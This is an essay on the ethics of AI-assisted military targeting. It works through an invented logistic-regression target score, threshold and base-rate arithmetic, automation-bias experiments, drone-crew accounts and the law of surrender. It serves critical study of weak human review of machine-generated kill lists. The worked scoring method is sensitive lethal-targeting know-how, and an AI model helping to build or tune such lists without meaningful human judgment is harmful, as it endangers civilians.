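1. Analysts collect the records of, say, 2,000 men whom the army already counts as fighters, and of 2,000 other residents whom they assume not to be.
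2. They choose features. Let *a* be the number of times someone changed phones this year, *b* his monthly calls with known members of the group, and *c* his monthly trips past its depot.
3. The program finds the weights that best separate the two groups. Suppose it arrives at *z* = 0.3*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.2*c* − 2.94.
4. It turns *z* into a score between 0 and 100 with the formula 100 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), and does this for every adult in the district, including those whom nobody suspected.
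5. Commanders set a threshold, here 80.
6. Everyone who reaches it goes on the list.

Elias changed phones six times, makes eight such calls a month and passes the depot four times. His *z* is 1.8 + 2.0 + 0.8 − 2.94 = 1.66, which gives him a score of 84. A phone dealer who tries out new handsets, has eight customers in the group and makes deliveries on the same road also gets 84. The program can't distinguish them because it has only these three numbers, which are the same for both.

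Real systems use many more features, and other programs may have produced some of them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute cites an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models on intercepted Arabic messages. In one case a model confused a word for "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list. Somebody caught that mistake, but if a mistranslation goes unnoticed, the next program in the chain processes it as if it were correct.

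### What the threshold does

In a larger invented population of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 are fighters. At a threshold of 80, the system finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of the civilians. It lists 27,000 fighters (90% of 30,000) and 9,700 civilians (1% of 970,000), or 36,700 people in all. Although the system is right about 99% of civilians, they make up 26% of the list because they far outnumber fighters in the population.

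The table adds invented rates for a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Fighters found | Others marked | Fighters listed | Others listed | Share of list who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 84% | 0.3% | 25,200 | 2,910 | 10% |
| 80 | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| 60 | 95% | 3% | 28,500 | 29,100 | 51% |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 adds 1,800 fighters and 6,790 other people. About four in five of the people added are not fighters, although the list as a whole is still 74% correct. A random sample of the whole list would not show this, because it measures the average. Lowering the threshold to 60 is worse, since only about one in fourteen of the people it adds is a fighter.

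The number of fighters in the population matters as much as the threshold. If there were 3,000 fighters instead of 30,000, the same system with the same threshold would list 2,700 fighters and 9,970 other people, so 79% of its list would be wrong. An army that kills or captures many of the fighters on its list and then runs the program again should expect the next list to be less reliable, even if the software hasn't changed.

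An individual score is just as easy to misread. Elias's 84 would mean an 84% chance that he is a fighter in the training data, where half the people were fighters, provided the program fits those data well. In a population where only 3% are fighters, the same evidence gives a chance of about 14%. The program is right about Elias, but it would be wrong about roughly six out of seven men with his score. An officer could hardly work this out from seeing "84" beside a photograph.

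Experience would not necessarily correct her either. If an army counts the men it has killed as fighters unless somebody proves otherwise, as the Obama administration reportedly did, its records will show few mistakes. Training the program on those records as new examples of fighters would lead it to repeat its errors.

### A classifier that never errs

These arguments are against inaccurate lists, and someone who doesn't care about dignity can accept them. To find out whether anything else is wrong, suppose the program makes no mistakes. It lists the 30,000 fighters and nobody else, it removes a man on the day he leaves the group, and the army knows it is this reliable.

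In *Crimes of Dispassion*, the political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz place the wrong in the process of killing, not in the effect of the strike. A bomb from an autonomous weapon burns and tears bodies just as one from a piloted drone does. But systematic killing, they argue, puts people into fixed categories that suppress the differences between them, including differences that might bear on whether killing them is just. Software goes further by breaking a person into data and reassembling the data to fit a class, for reasons that may have little to do with who he is or what he intends. They write that people deserve to be free from attack by systems that "lack the capacity to properly assess and weigh their moral worth".

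Renic and Schwarz are writing about autonomous weapons, but they think the problem is older and wider than those weapons. Their examples include British drives against guerrillas in the Boer War, in which commanders measured success by a weekly "bag", and the American body count in Vietnam. They say they are not equating these with genocide, though they discuss Nazi camps to show the process at its most extreme. They also cite the American drone programme, which at first targeted confirmed terrorists at the highest level, until the standard slipped as the killing became routine. Obama later said he had needed reforms to remind everyone that "this isn't target practice".

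There are three complaints here, and the perfect classifier affects them differently. The first is that categories leave out facts that matter to whether a person may be killed. If being a fighter is all that matters, the perfect classifier leaves out nothing relevant. If it also matters that a man joined under threat, or that he is about to quit, the complaint stands, although it applies equally to every army that targets people by status.

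The objection that AI systems cannot weigh a person's worth also applies to a perfectly accurate system, since a program could identify every combatant correctly without understanding what a life is worth. It may be decisive against autonomous weapons. But when an officer approves the strike, someone in the process can weigh that worth, and the question becomes whether she does.

Renic and Schwarz's most practical worry is that routine weakens restraint. They take three causes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman: authority that seems to settle the moral question in advance, routine that leaves few moments for a decision, and dehumanization of the victims. Perfect accuracy would not prevent any of these and might strengthen the authority. Human approval doesn't prevent them either, judging by the drone programme, in which people decided on the strikes. The evidence is historical and selective,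 and a defender of the practice could point to well-run campaigns in which restraint held. Even if the worry is justified, it gives an army a reason to avoid the practice but does not show that Elias in particular was wronged.

German constitutional law offers a more exact idea of what the wrong to Elias might be. *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) describes the Federal Constitutional Court's "object formula," under which the state may not make a human being a mere object of its action. Orwat writes about loans, jobs and welfare, not war. He objects that scoring judges individuals by information about groups without examining the individuals themselves. Often the groups do not even include the person being judged, just as Elias was not among the 2,000 fighters whose records trained the program.

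With a perfect classifier, however, this argument loses much of its force. The officer now knows that Elias is a fighter as surely as she knows anything, and she can truthfully tell him that she is attacking him for that reason. She is still not acquainted with the conduct that makes him a fighter. Courts have a related difficulty with verdicts that rest on statistics alone, but most of what any of us knows comes from sources whose workings we don't understand. If attacking a man because he is a fighter is compatible with his dignity, it is hard to see why identifying him by a flawless method should violate it.

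### The uniform objection

Armies have always killed people for belonging to a category. A soldier who shoots at someone in an enemy uniform across a field does not know who that person is, and the law does not require her to find out. One could describe the uniform as a profile with a single feature. Scoring software uses dozens of features, so if anything its choice of target reflects more about the individual.

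Renic and Schwarz grant that soldiers have always sorted people by uniforms and insignia, and say that data now replaces these signs where they are missing. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects armies with AI to define typical scenarios beforehand and use them to judge from observable behaviour whether civilians are taking part in hostilities, much as in signature strikes. He also expects preset levels of probability to replace the "reasonable commander" standard. The scenarios would then mark a farmer who fights at night as a uniform marks a soldier, but the farmer wouldn't know he was marked.

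The most important difference is that a person picked out by a score doesn't know which behavior marked him. Wearing a uniform, even as a conscript, is a public sign of membership, and both sides know what it means and what it exposes the wearer to. People don't change phones or drive past a depot to signal anything. According to Just Security, one purpose of the law of war is to let civilians know which actions and associations put them in danger, so that they can protect themselves. They can't avoid a pattern if they don't know what it is. Orwat similarly distinguishes openly stated criteria, such as an age limit, from learned ones that neither the people affected nor the public can examine.

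Elias is in a poor position to make this argument. He hides among civilians for protection, so he can hardly object that the army looked for less obvious signs once he had removed the obvious one. His neighbours, including the phone dealer, can make the argument because they hid nothing and have to live under a rule that nobody has told them. If the classifier were perfect, they would not be killed under that rule, but they would still have no way of knowing they were safe.

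A uniformed soldier also has a recognised way to stop being a target. He can be discharged or put up his hands, and others can see that his position has changed. This matters more than his being able to take off the uniform, since a conscript who deserts may face a firing squad from his own side, and a soldier asleep in barracks is a lawful target with or without his uniform. With a real scoring system, a man who leaves the group still has last year's calls in his record, and if he gets rid of his phone to break with his old friends, he raises his score. A program could give old data less weight, and the perfect classifier would drop him at once, but he has no way to tell any program that he has left.

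The uniform objection therefore defeats the claim that killing by category always violates dignity. But a score is not equivalent to a uniform, because a uniform is a sign that the wearer or his army displays, while a score is inferred from ordinary habits. Some signatures are closer to a uniform, such as loading rockets onto a truck, because a man doing that knows why somebody might shoot at him.

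### A reviewer who sees only the score

An army that admits its software makes mistakes will naturally reply that a human reviews the result. According to Orwat, the German constitutional lawyer Wolfram Höfling suggests that when the state treats someone partly as an object, one should ask whether compensating mechanisms still secure his standing as a subject. Human approval might be such a mechanism.

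A reviewer who sees only the score can't treat Elias as a person, because she has no grounds for treating him differently from the phone dealer. If she approves everyone above the threshold, her decision repeats step six of the calculation. If she is cautious and approves only those above 90, she has moved the threshold. She may hesitate and feel the seriousness of what she is doing, which a program can't, but all she knows about him is a number. Khlaaf calls the separation between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial" in practice because of automation bias, but this reviewer would have the same problem even without that bias and with unlimited time.

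Information from other sources changes that. Suppose that in the population of a million, reviewers check each of the 36,700 entries against sources that the program did not use. They clear 80% of the non-fighters and mistakenly clear 5% of the fighters. The list falls to 27,590 people, and the share who are not fighters drops from 26% to 7%. The gain depends on the sources being independent. The analysts in Amanullah's case checked a phone by studying its calls, but they would have learned more from a local news broadcast. The slide with Zaidan's score also mentioned that he worked for Al Jazeera, which could explain the whole pattern to a reviewer who read it. But the slide wrongly listed him as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, so adding details to an entry does not always make it more accurate.

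The reviewer makes the repair by learning something about this man that the score leaves out and being able to reject him as a target because of it. The human-approval claim requires less than that. If the classifier were perfect, nothing she learned could correct the finding that Elias is a fighter. She might still find a reason to spare him, but only by looking at more than the score.

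## How much attention does recognition require?

Looking at more than the score takes time, and critics most often complain that human review of AI-nominated targets is too short. They assume that an officer who spent longer on Elias would come closer to treating him as a person. Drone crews are a good test of this assumption, because some of them watch one man for days before they kill him.

### Watching one man for days

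The pilot of an armed drone and the sensor operator, who aims its camera and guides its missiles, may sit in Nevada while the aircraft circles over Afghanistan. Image analysts at another base often watch the same video. Before a planned strike, the crew and analysts follow a man through his routine to confirm who he is and to learn when he is away from other people. In 2012 Hernando Ortega, an Air Force surgeon, told The New York Times that crews saw a man do bad things and then go about his ordinary life, and that this familiarity could make it harder to pull the trigger. In the same article, Colonel D. Scott Brenton, a drone pilot, described watching parents with their children and boys playing football. He said he felt no emotional attachment to the enemy and did his duty.

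Some operators took it harder. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, told GQ in 2013 that he watched a wounded man bleed to death on an infrared screen until the body was as cool as the ground. Psychologists use the term moral injury for lasting distress from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's moral beliefs. Because it can occur in people who were never in danger, it fits drone crews better than a diagnosis based on fear.

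Wayne Chappelle and other Air Force researchers (2014) surveyed 1,084 drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with the usual 10 to 18% of troops returning from deployment. Two other Air Force researchers, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013), compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had more mental-health diagnoses, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, earlier diagnoses, deployments and length of service.

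Most crews, then, do not fall ill, though these figures would miss much moral injury. Even a perfect count of distress would be a poor measure of recognition, because night shifts and staff shortages also cause distress, and a calm operator may have thought hard about the man he killed. People can also feel guilt without having watched anyone. *Crimes of Dispassion* opens with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima but felt immense guilt.

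Philosophers interpret the crews' experience in opposite ways. Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer with a doctorate in philosophy who flew Predator drones, argues in *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022) that physical distance matters less than critics suppose. He points out that crews watch their targets for longer than most other pilots do, know they are killing a human being, and have to judge when a shot is right. Grégoire Chamayou, in *A Theory of the Drone* (2013 in French), emphasises that the crew see a man who cannot see them, on a screen that shows enough to aim at but not his face. He thinks this makes killing easier. He also distrusts stories of traumatised operators, which he thinks give the killers some of the moral credit due to warriors and do nothing for the people they kill.

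Chamayou's point about one-way sight can't settle the matter if Nagel's account is right, since an ambush is just as one-sided and Nagel's principle does not rule out ambushes. But Chamayou draws attention to the purpose of the watching. A crew that follows a man to find out when he will be alone watches him with great care, and that care may spare his family. The crew is not, however, asking whether he should die. Someone else decided that before the crew took off, and the crew may watch him for days without reconsidering that decision.

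### Long attention without recognition

On 21 February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for more than three hours, trying to work out whether the convoy was coming to attack American special forces on the ground nearby. Analysts in Florida reported seeing children. The crew doubted the report and, according to transcripts that the Los Angeles Times obtained, took the travellers' morning prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, killing up to 23 civilians. The military's inquiry, under Major General Timothy McHale, blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting and failures at the command posts that were supposed to question it.

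The crew had three hours, more than five hundred times the twenty seconds that one Israeli officer reported taking for each name from Lavender, but they used the time badly, fitting each new detail into their theory about the convoy. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for evidence against that theory.

Long surveillance can also make people lose sight of a target as a person. The intelligence source who said that analysts stopped using a man's actual name was speaking to The Intercept for its 2015 drone documents. *Crimes of Dispassion* quotes a fuller passage, in which he says that the man became just a "selector" and gives the special operations community's view of the people it hunted: "They have no rights. They have no dignity." Analysts dropped the name late in what he called the target's life cycle, after long surveillance. He thought this habit dehumanized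 people "before you've even encountered the moral question" of whether killing them was legitimate.

This is one anonymous man's account of a closed world, and Renic and Schwarz qualify it in a note. They say that this kind of dehumanization worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone crews stress intimacy and strain. The difference may be that the crew watched a figure walking to a market, while the analyst followed an identifier. If so, how long they watched mattered less than whether what they saw on the screen looked like a person.

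### Following a machine's advice

Most evidence about quick review comes from experiments on automation bias, which measure whether people change their answers to agree with a machine, not whether they recognise anyone. The experiments are still relevant to recognition, because an officer who merely repeats the software's verdict has paid no attention of her own to the person on the list.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people played the operator of an armed drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Next, eight aerial pictures flashed by for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol that meant "enemy" or "civilian". One picture came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol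 it had carried and rate how sure they were. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random and contradicted theirs half the time. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their answer 58% of the time, and the 423 online participants in the second did so 67% of the time, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first group and from 65% to 41%, worse than chance, in the second. People reversed 65% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed in a text box, nearly as many as when a humanoid talked and gestured. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

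The final picture stayed on the screen for as long as participants wanted, so time pressure at the moment of choice did not cause these results. Looking longer could not help them, because the symbol was gone and the picture held no other clue. An officer with an hour to decide and only Elias's score to go on would be in much the same position.

The task was also a memory game that, as Holbrook and colleagues point out, does not resemble real targeting. It was difficult but not especially stressful, and the participants were not soldiers. In one respect, though, it favored human judgment more than list-based approval does, because participants committed to an answer before they heard the machine's. A reviewer of a list usually starts from the machine's answer.

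Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simpler task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a teammate described as either an AI program or a human analyst. They switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Switching was only about three percentage points more common in the harder rounds, where they had less time and could see less of the aircraft.

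The title refers to how people's chance of switching answers on an AI program's advice changed with their knowledge of AI. It was about 20% for those with the least background, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. The proposed explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. However, the estimate for the most knowledgeable depends on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both test questions about AI correctly. Switching can also be a good decision, and the 23% counts people who moved from a wrong answer to a right one along with those the machine misled.

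Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated these cases. They gave the aeroplane task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were no older than 25 and had been to university. In the easier rounds, anyone could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9%. In the easier rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

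Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust good machines far more often than they trust bad ones. The 45% figure is hard to accept as it stands. Only about half the advice was correct, so the cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice, though they had scored 77% when practicing. The count probably includes rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

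Their other finding is more useful. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. That is roughly how one would want officers to behave. But Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

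The largest test on soldiers found even less sign of blind trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, they showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", above all when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same work, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He says that participants approved strikes more readily when the recommendation came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, but that the gap disappeared when they got more detailed information.

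These results weaken the common assumption that soldiers will automatically follow the software's recommendations, but they do not show that soldiers review targets well. The experiments compare trust in software with trust in an intelligence officer, so they might find no automation bias even among people who approved too many strikes recommended by either. Soldiers who know that researchers are studying them may also be more careful than on an ordinary shift, as a reader of Schneier's blog suggested.

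In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The trainees controlled a remote gun and could shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried labels, like those of image-recognition software, that named what the stranger was holding, and some of the labels were wrong. Whether a label was right, wrong or missing had no significant effect on whether trainees made the correct choice. But in one series of clips, they were much more likely to choose correctly when the stranger had a rifle than when he had a camera.

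The clips lasted about twenty seconds. The trainees watched a person's movements and hands, ignored the machine's labels and trusted their own eyes, sometimes mistakenly. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may explain part of the result. In the drone game, by contrast, people had only a fading memory to check the machine against, and they relied on the machine. The Israeli experiments fit this pattern if detailed information works by giving people something to judge for themselves. On this evidence, what a reviewer can see affects her independence at least as much as how long she looks.

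### How restraint wears away

Each of these experiments takes a fresh participant through a few choices, whereas a real reviewer may approve dozens of names a day for weeks, on orders. Renic and Schwarz take their three causes of weakened restraint from Herbert Kelman, who was interested in how such conditions affect people. In his 1973 writing on massacres, he focused less on why people hate their victims than on what weakens the ordinary inhibition against killing them.

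Under authorization, the person who carries out the violence gets involved, in Kelman's words, "without really making a decision". Routinization leaves few moments for a decision and lets people concentrate on doing each task properly without thinking about what the task is for. Kelman thought that dehumanization happened to the perpetrators as well as the victims, because the perpetrators lose the sense of acting on their own judgment.

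In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz apply this to humans who approve AI-nominated targets. Writing about Israel's Gospel system, they call the comfort people take in a human decision-maker misplaced. Operators rarely know what data the system used, how its makers measured success or what the latest update changed. Under time pressure, they tend to act rather than hold back. Renic and Schwarz add in *Crimes of Dispassion* that a computer has its own authority because it seems neutral and cleverer than its users, and that this can silence people of any rank.

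The officer who approves Elias as a target shows how the processes could work together. Her commanders have adopted the list, so his place on it looks like a decision someone senior has already made. Her task is to check a photograph and move on, and she can do that conscientiously, even with pride in her accuracy, without thinking that a man will die at nine o'clock. On the screen he is an entry with a number. She may be following the procedure without hating him or trusting the software more than she should.

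For this reason the experiments do not refute Kelman's account. Kahn and colleagues concede that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior decisions are at fault, not operator bias. In a footnote they doubt reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds, and attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, the reviewers were obeying their commanders, which is authorization, and better training against automation bias would not have changed much.

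A related worry is that a machine lets people feel less responsible. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which someone relies on a system partly to avoid guilt if things go wrong, and "moral deskilling", the gradual loss of moral judgment in people who seldom have to use it. A similar concern arises in American death-penalty law about jurors who think the real decision belongs to somebody else. The Australian experiment was too short to test for moral buffering or deskilling.

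Kelman set out to explain atrocities, but every army also authorizes and routinizes lawful killing. A surgeon, too, works by routine and under authority without forgetting that the patient is a person. Routine can even protect people, as when a checklist reminds a tired officer to ask who else lives in the house. Renic and Schwarz accept that systematic methods are not always wrong. Their argument gives good reason to suspect a process in which the officer only has to confirm, but the presence of a routine doesn't show whether a particular officer thought about a particular man.

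### When the machine is right

Heller thinks the fear of deference leaves out the opposite problem, that people also disregard machines they have no reason to doubt. He grants that automation bias is real and powerful, but argues that in a team of humans and machines it does harm only when the machine's recommendations are inaccurate. When they are accurate, the human is likely to cause the trouble by disregarding them. So he wants humans in the loop if we cannot trust the machine, and out of it if we can.

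Both failures have killed people. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems, which crews habitually left on automated settings, misidentified aircraft and killed three people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

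A small calculation supports Heller. Suppose software classifies 95% of people correctly, and an officer overrules it in one case out of ten, only out of a general distrust of computers. She turns 9.5% of the cases from right to wrong and 0.5% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 95% to 86%. People would be wrongly killed or wrongly spared because a human was in the loop. Anyone who wants human approval for the sake of accuracy has to show that the human knows something the software doesn't.

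This is a strong answer to a worry about error, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks Elias is owed recognition. Elias is a fighter and the software was right about him, so when the officer approves his entry, no mistake occurs, and by Heller's measure nothing has gone wrong. If she has thought only about the photograph, the complaint that nobody considered him still stands. Making the software better would not help either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera finding that people make more errors of automation bias when a machine is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more reliable list may therefore get less attention from the people who approve it.

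Recognition is an attitude toward Elias, so neither trusting nor distrusting the software supplies it. An officer who overrules one entry in ten because she dislikes computers has not considered the men she spares. A military that cites the Israeli experiments to show that its officers aren't rubber stamps has therefore answered a charge of carelessness, but experiments of this kind don't test whether those officers had the man in mind.

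Heller could reply, like the sceptic about Elias's death, that nobody should care what an officer was thinking if the same people live and die. People who believe in recognition will disagree, but they should accept part of Heller's case, because recognition requires accuracy even though accuracy alone doesn't produce it. An officer can study a file for an hour and reach a sincere judgment about a man who lays mines, but if the file confuses him with his cousin, she has recognised the wrong person.

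### What the length of a review can tell us

Three cases suggest that time alone is not enough for recognition. The Uruzgan crew had hours but were not open to being wrong. The analysts working from selectors had longer but had no person in view. The players of the drone game could take as long as they liked but had no evidence to weigh.

Recognition does not always take long. Nagel's soldier facing a grenade thrower has perhaps a second, and the officer with the patrol's report on Elias needed only a few. But the patrol may have spent days lying near the road, and her quick decision relied on that work. Recognition requires that somebody has paid attention to the man himself, and that the person who decides to kill him considers what they found. The time can be spent at either stage. With Elias's actual entry, nobody spent that time, since no analyst ever studied him and the officer sees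 only a face, a number and an address.

A short review is therefore stronger evidence that recognition was absent than a long review is that it occurred. A long review may be empty, as in Uruzgan, but recognition is almost ruled out when the review is too short for anyone to read a reason and no analyst has examined the list. The pace of nomination matters because it limits the time available for each review. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds a hundred targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. A single team working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could give each target twenty hours in the slower process but under ten minutes in the faster one. The team would need to grow more than a hundredfold to give each target as much attention as before.

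To an outsider, how often an officer refuses a name may be better evidence of her attention than how long she spends on each one. If one entry in ten is wrong, and errors fall at random, the chance that sixty entries contain no error is about 0.2%. So an officer who approves sixty names in a row has almost certainly approved somebody she should not have, however long she took. Refusals are no guide if the list is flawless, because even the most attentive officer would have no mistaken entries to refuse. An outsider would then have to ask her, for a few names chosen at random, why she approved this man and what would have stopped her. If her only answer is that he was on the list, more time would not have helped.

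Armies could also change the order in which the officer sees information. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such measures have reduced excessive trust in an experiment about planning healthy meals, a very different task from reviewing targets. In Elias's case, the officer would read what the army knows about him and write down her own view before the 84 appeared. This would take longer, and it would work only if the file contained information about him.

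## Can someone approving a list show mercy or accept a surrender?

Suppose an officer reads Elias's full file and writes down her own view before she sees the 84. She still makes her decision at two in the afternoon, seven hours before he dies. In that time he might surrender, or do something that would make a soldier who saw it lower her rifle. The officer may have thought hard about him and still be unable to stop the attack when a reason to do so appears. The ability to refrain is therefore a separate requirement from careful judgment.

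### Appealing to the enemy

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns (2017), who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that a person attacked by an autonomous weapon loses something even if the weapon hits only lawful targets. He wrote that a man whom soldiers may lawfully kill still has other rights, including a right to dignity. In his view, an autonomous weapon turns that man into an object to destroy, with "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Heyns conceded that people under attack in modern war often have no real chance to make such an appeal, but he wrote that the hope of one has never completely disappeared and that people need hope. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he had warned that machines set to the legal minimum could not do more than the law required, as soldiers sometimes do.

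The words "futile or not" imply that an appeal's value doesn't lie only in the lives it saves. A man who begs a soldier for his life and dies anyway has still spoken to someone who could have spared him. Elias can't speak to the officer, but he couldn't speak to a pilot either. If the objection is only that the victim has nobody to plead with, it also applies to most bombing.

Heyns did not object to most bombing. He accepted weapons under meaningful human control, provided that somebody considers whether force is necessary in the particular case. He objected to autonomous weapons partly because their makers and users decide to kill in advance and in the abstract, without knowing the full circumstances. The officer's approval concerns only Elias, so it is not abstract, but she does give it in advance.

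### What the soldiers saw

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected five stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a man run along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but said he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, and this man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

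Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the same war, had an Austrian in his sights when the man lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. He thought that picking out a single man to kill was different from leading a thousand men against a thousand others.

These soldiers had learned nothing that changed the enemy's legal position. Walzer stresses that the rules of war let soldiers kill enemies who are bathing, smoking or holding up their trousers. But the soldiers saw that the man in front of them was not only an enemy, and for a moment this mattered more to them than the fact that he was one. Walzer thinks such refusals to shoot are central to the rules of war, because saying that someone has a right to life means recognising him as a fellow creature.

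The detail that stopped each man was visible only at the moment of attack, so no target profile or file would have included it. The man who saw it was also holding the weapon, but even that did not always save the target. Graves handed his rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. Graves had refused only to shoot the man himself, and in an army that divides its work, one person can often refuse only their own part.

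Lussu's story raises a difficulty for approving targets from a list. He was willing to fight an army but not to kill one man singled out from it. Each entry on a list is also one man singled out, but the officer who approves the strike doesn't see what stopped Lussu.

### The law of surrender

Unlike sparing the man in the bath, sparing a man who surrenders is a legal duty. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on a person whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat (out of the fight). An attacker who misses a surrender therefore has an excuse only if the mistake was reasonable. Killing a fighter who has surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. The Protocol also requires attackers to call off an attack if the target turns out to have special protection, so an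 attack that was lawful when the officer approved it at two o'clock can be unlawful by eight.

No treaty lists the signs of surrender. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) describes the usual ones. Foot soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands, while a tank crew turns the main gun away and climbs out. A white flag traditionally means only that its bearers want to talk. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender under a white flag, and enemy fire killed them. Apparently one group of Argentines was surrendering and another was not.

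Surrendering to an aircraft is harder still. The people on the ground can't talk to the crew, the crew may see very little of them, and the aircraft can't land to take prisoners. Under the American law of war manual, an offer of surrender protects people only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Its example is gunners who fire at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second attacks. Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition because the Protocol does not contain it, and because a surrender is not an offer that an enemy may turn down. They also cite a manual on air warfare under which a unit that cannot hold its prisoners must let them go unharmed.

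Their reading fits the treaty better and doesn't require pilots to do the impossible. The words "should be recognised" already excuse a pilot who could not have seen the gunners' hands in time, but not one who saw them and had nowhere to put the prisoners.

A soldier can surrender to an army whose soldiers he cannot see if that army has set up a way for him to do it, so the difficulty is partly one of organisation. In the current war, Ukraine has flown drones with loudspeakers over Russian positions to invite soldiers to surrender. According to Jasutis and colleagues, a soldier who accepts the offer calls a hotline, whose staff record his details and pass them to special military units.

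### From approval to impact

Suppose Elias's enemy has a hotline too. At eight o'clock Elias calls it, gives his name and says he is finished with the group. The woman who answers tells him to go home, leave any weapons outside and wait for a patrol. He does as she says, and at nine his phone reaches the address.

| Time | What happens | Who could notice a reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | The officer approves the entry | The officer, if the file contains one |
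| 2 to 8 p.m. | A program follows the phone | Nobody |
| 8 p.m. | Elias calls to surrender | The woman on the hotline, who can't see the target list |
| 9 p.m. | The phone reaches his address and an operator gets an alert | The operator, but the screen shows only an address and an approval |
| Minutes later | An aircraft arrives | The pilot, who sees a roof |
| The last half-minute | The bomb falls | Nobody, unless someone is watching and can steer it away |

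Elias has clearly expressed an intention to surrender and has done nothing hostile since, so he has a strong claim to be hors de combat. The army knows this through one of its employees. People are involved at almost every stage, and three of them could stop the attack, but the employee, who is the only person with a reason to stop it, is not one of the three.

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) asks whether armies may use autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which strike targets under observation soon after someone releases them, from weapons on a "long leash", which may roam for a long time before choosing a target. A torpedo can run for up to forty minutes. If its target surrenders in that time, the result is a tragedy but not a crime, because whoever fired the torpedo had first checked that the target had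 not surrendered. When a weapon searches for weeks, nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered.

Elias was killed seven hours after the officer approved the entry on the list. That is about ten times as long as the torpedo's run, though the weapon was an ordinary bomb with a human pilot. The gap between human judgment and the strike is best measured from the last moment when somebody looked for a reason not to attack. If the pilot looked, the gap was half a minute. If nobody looked after the officer approved the entry, it was seven hours, even though other people handled the attack in between.

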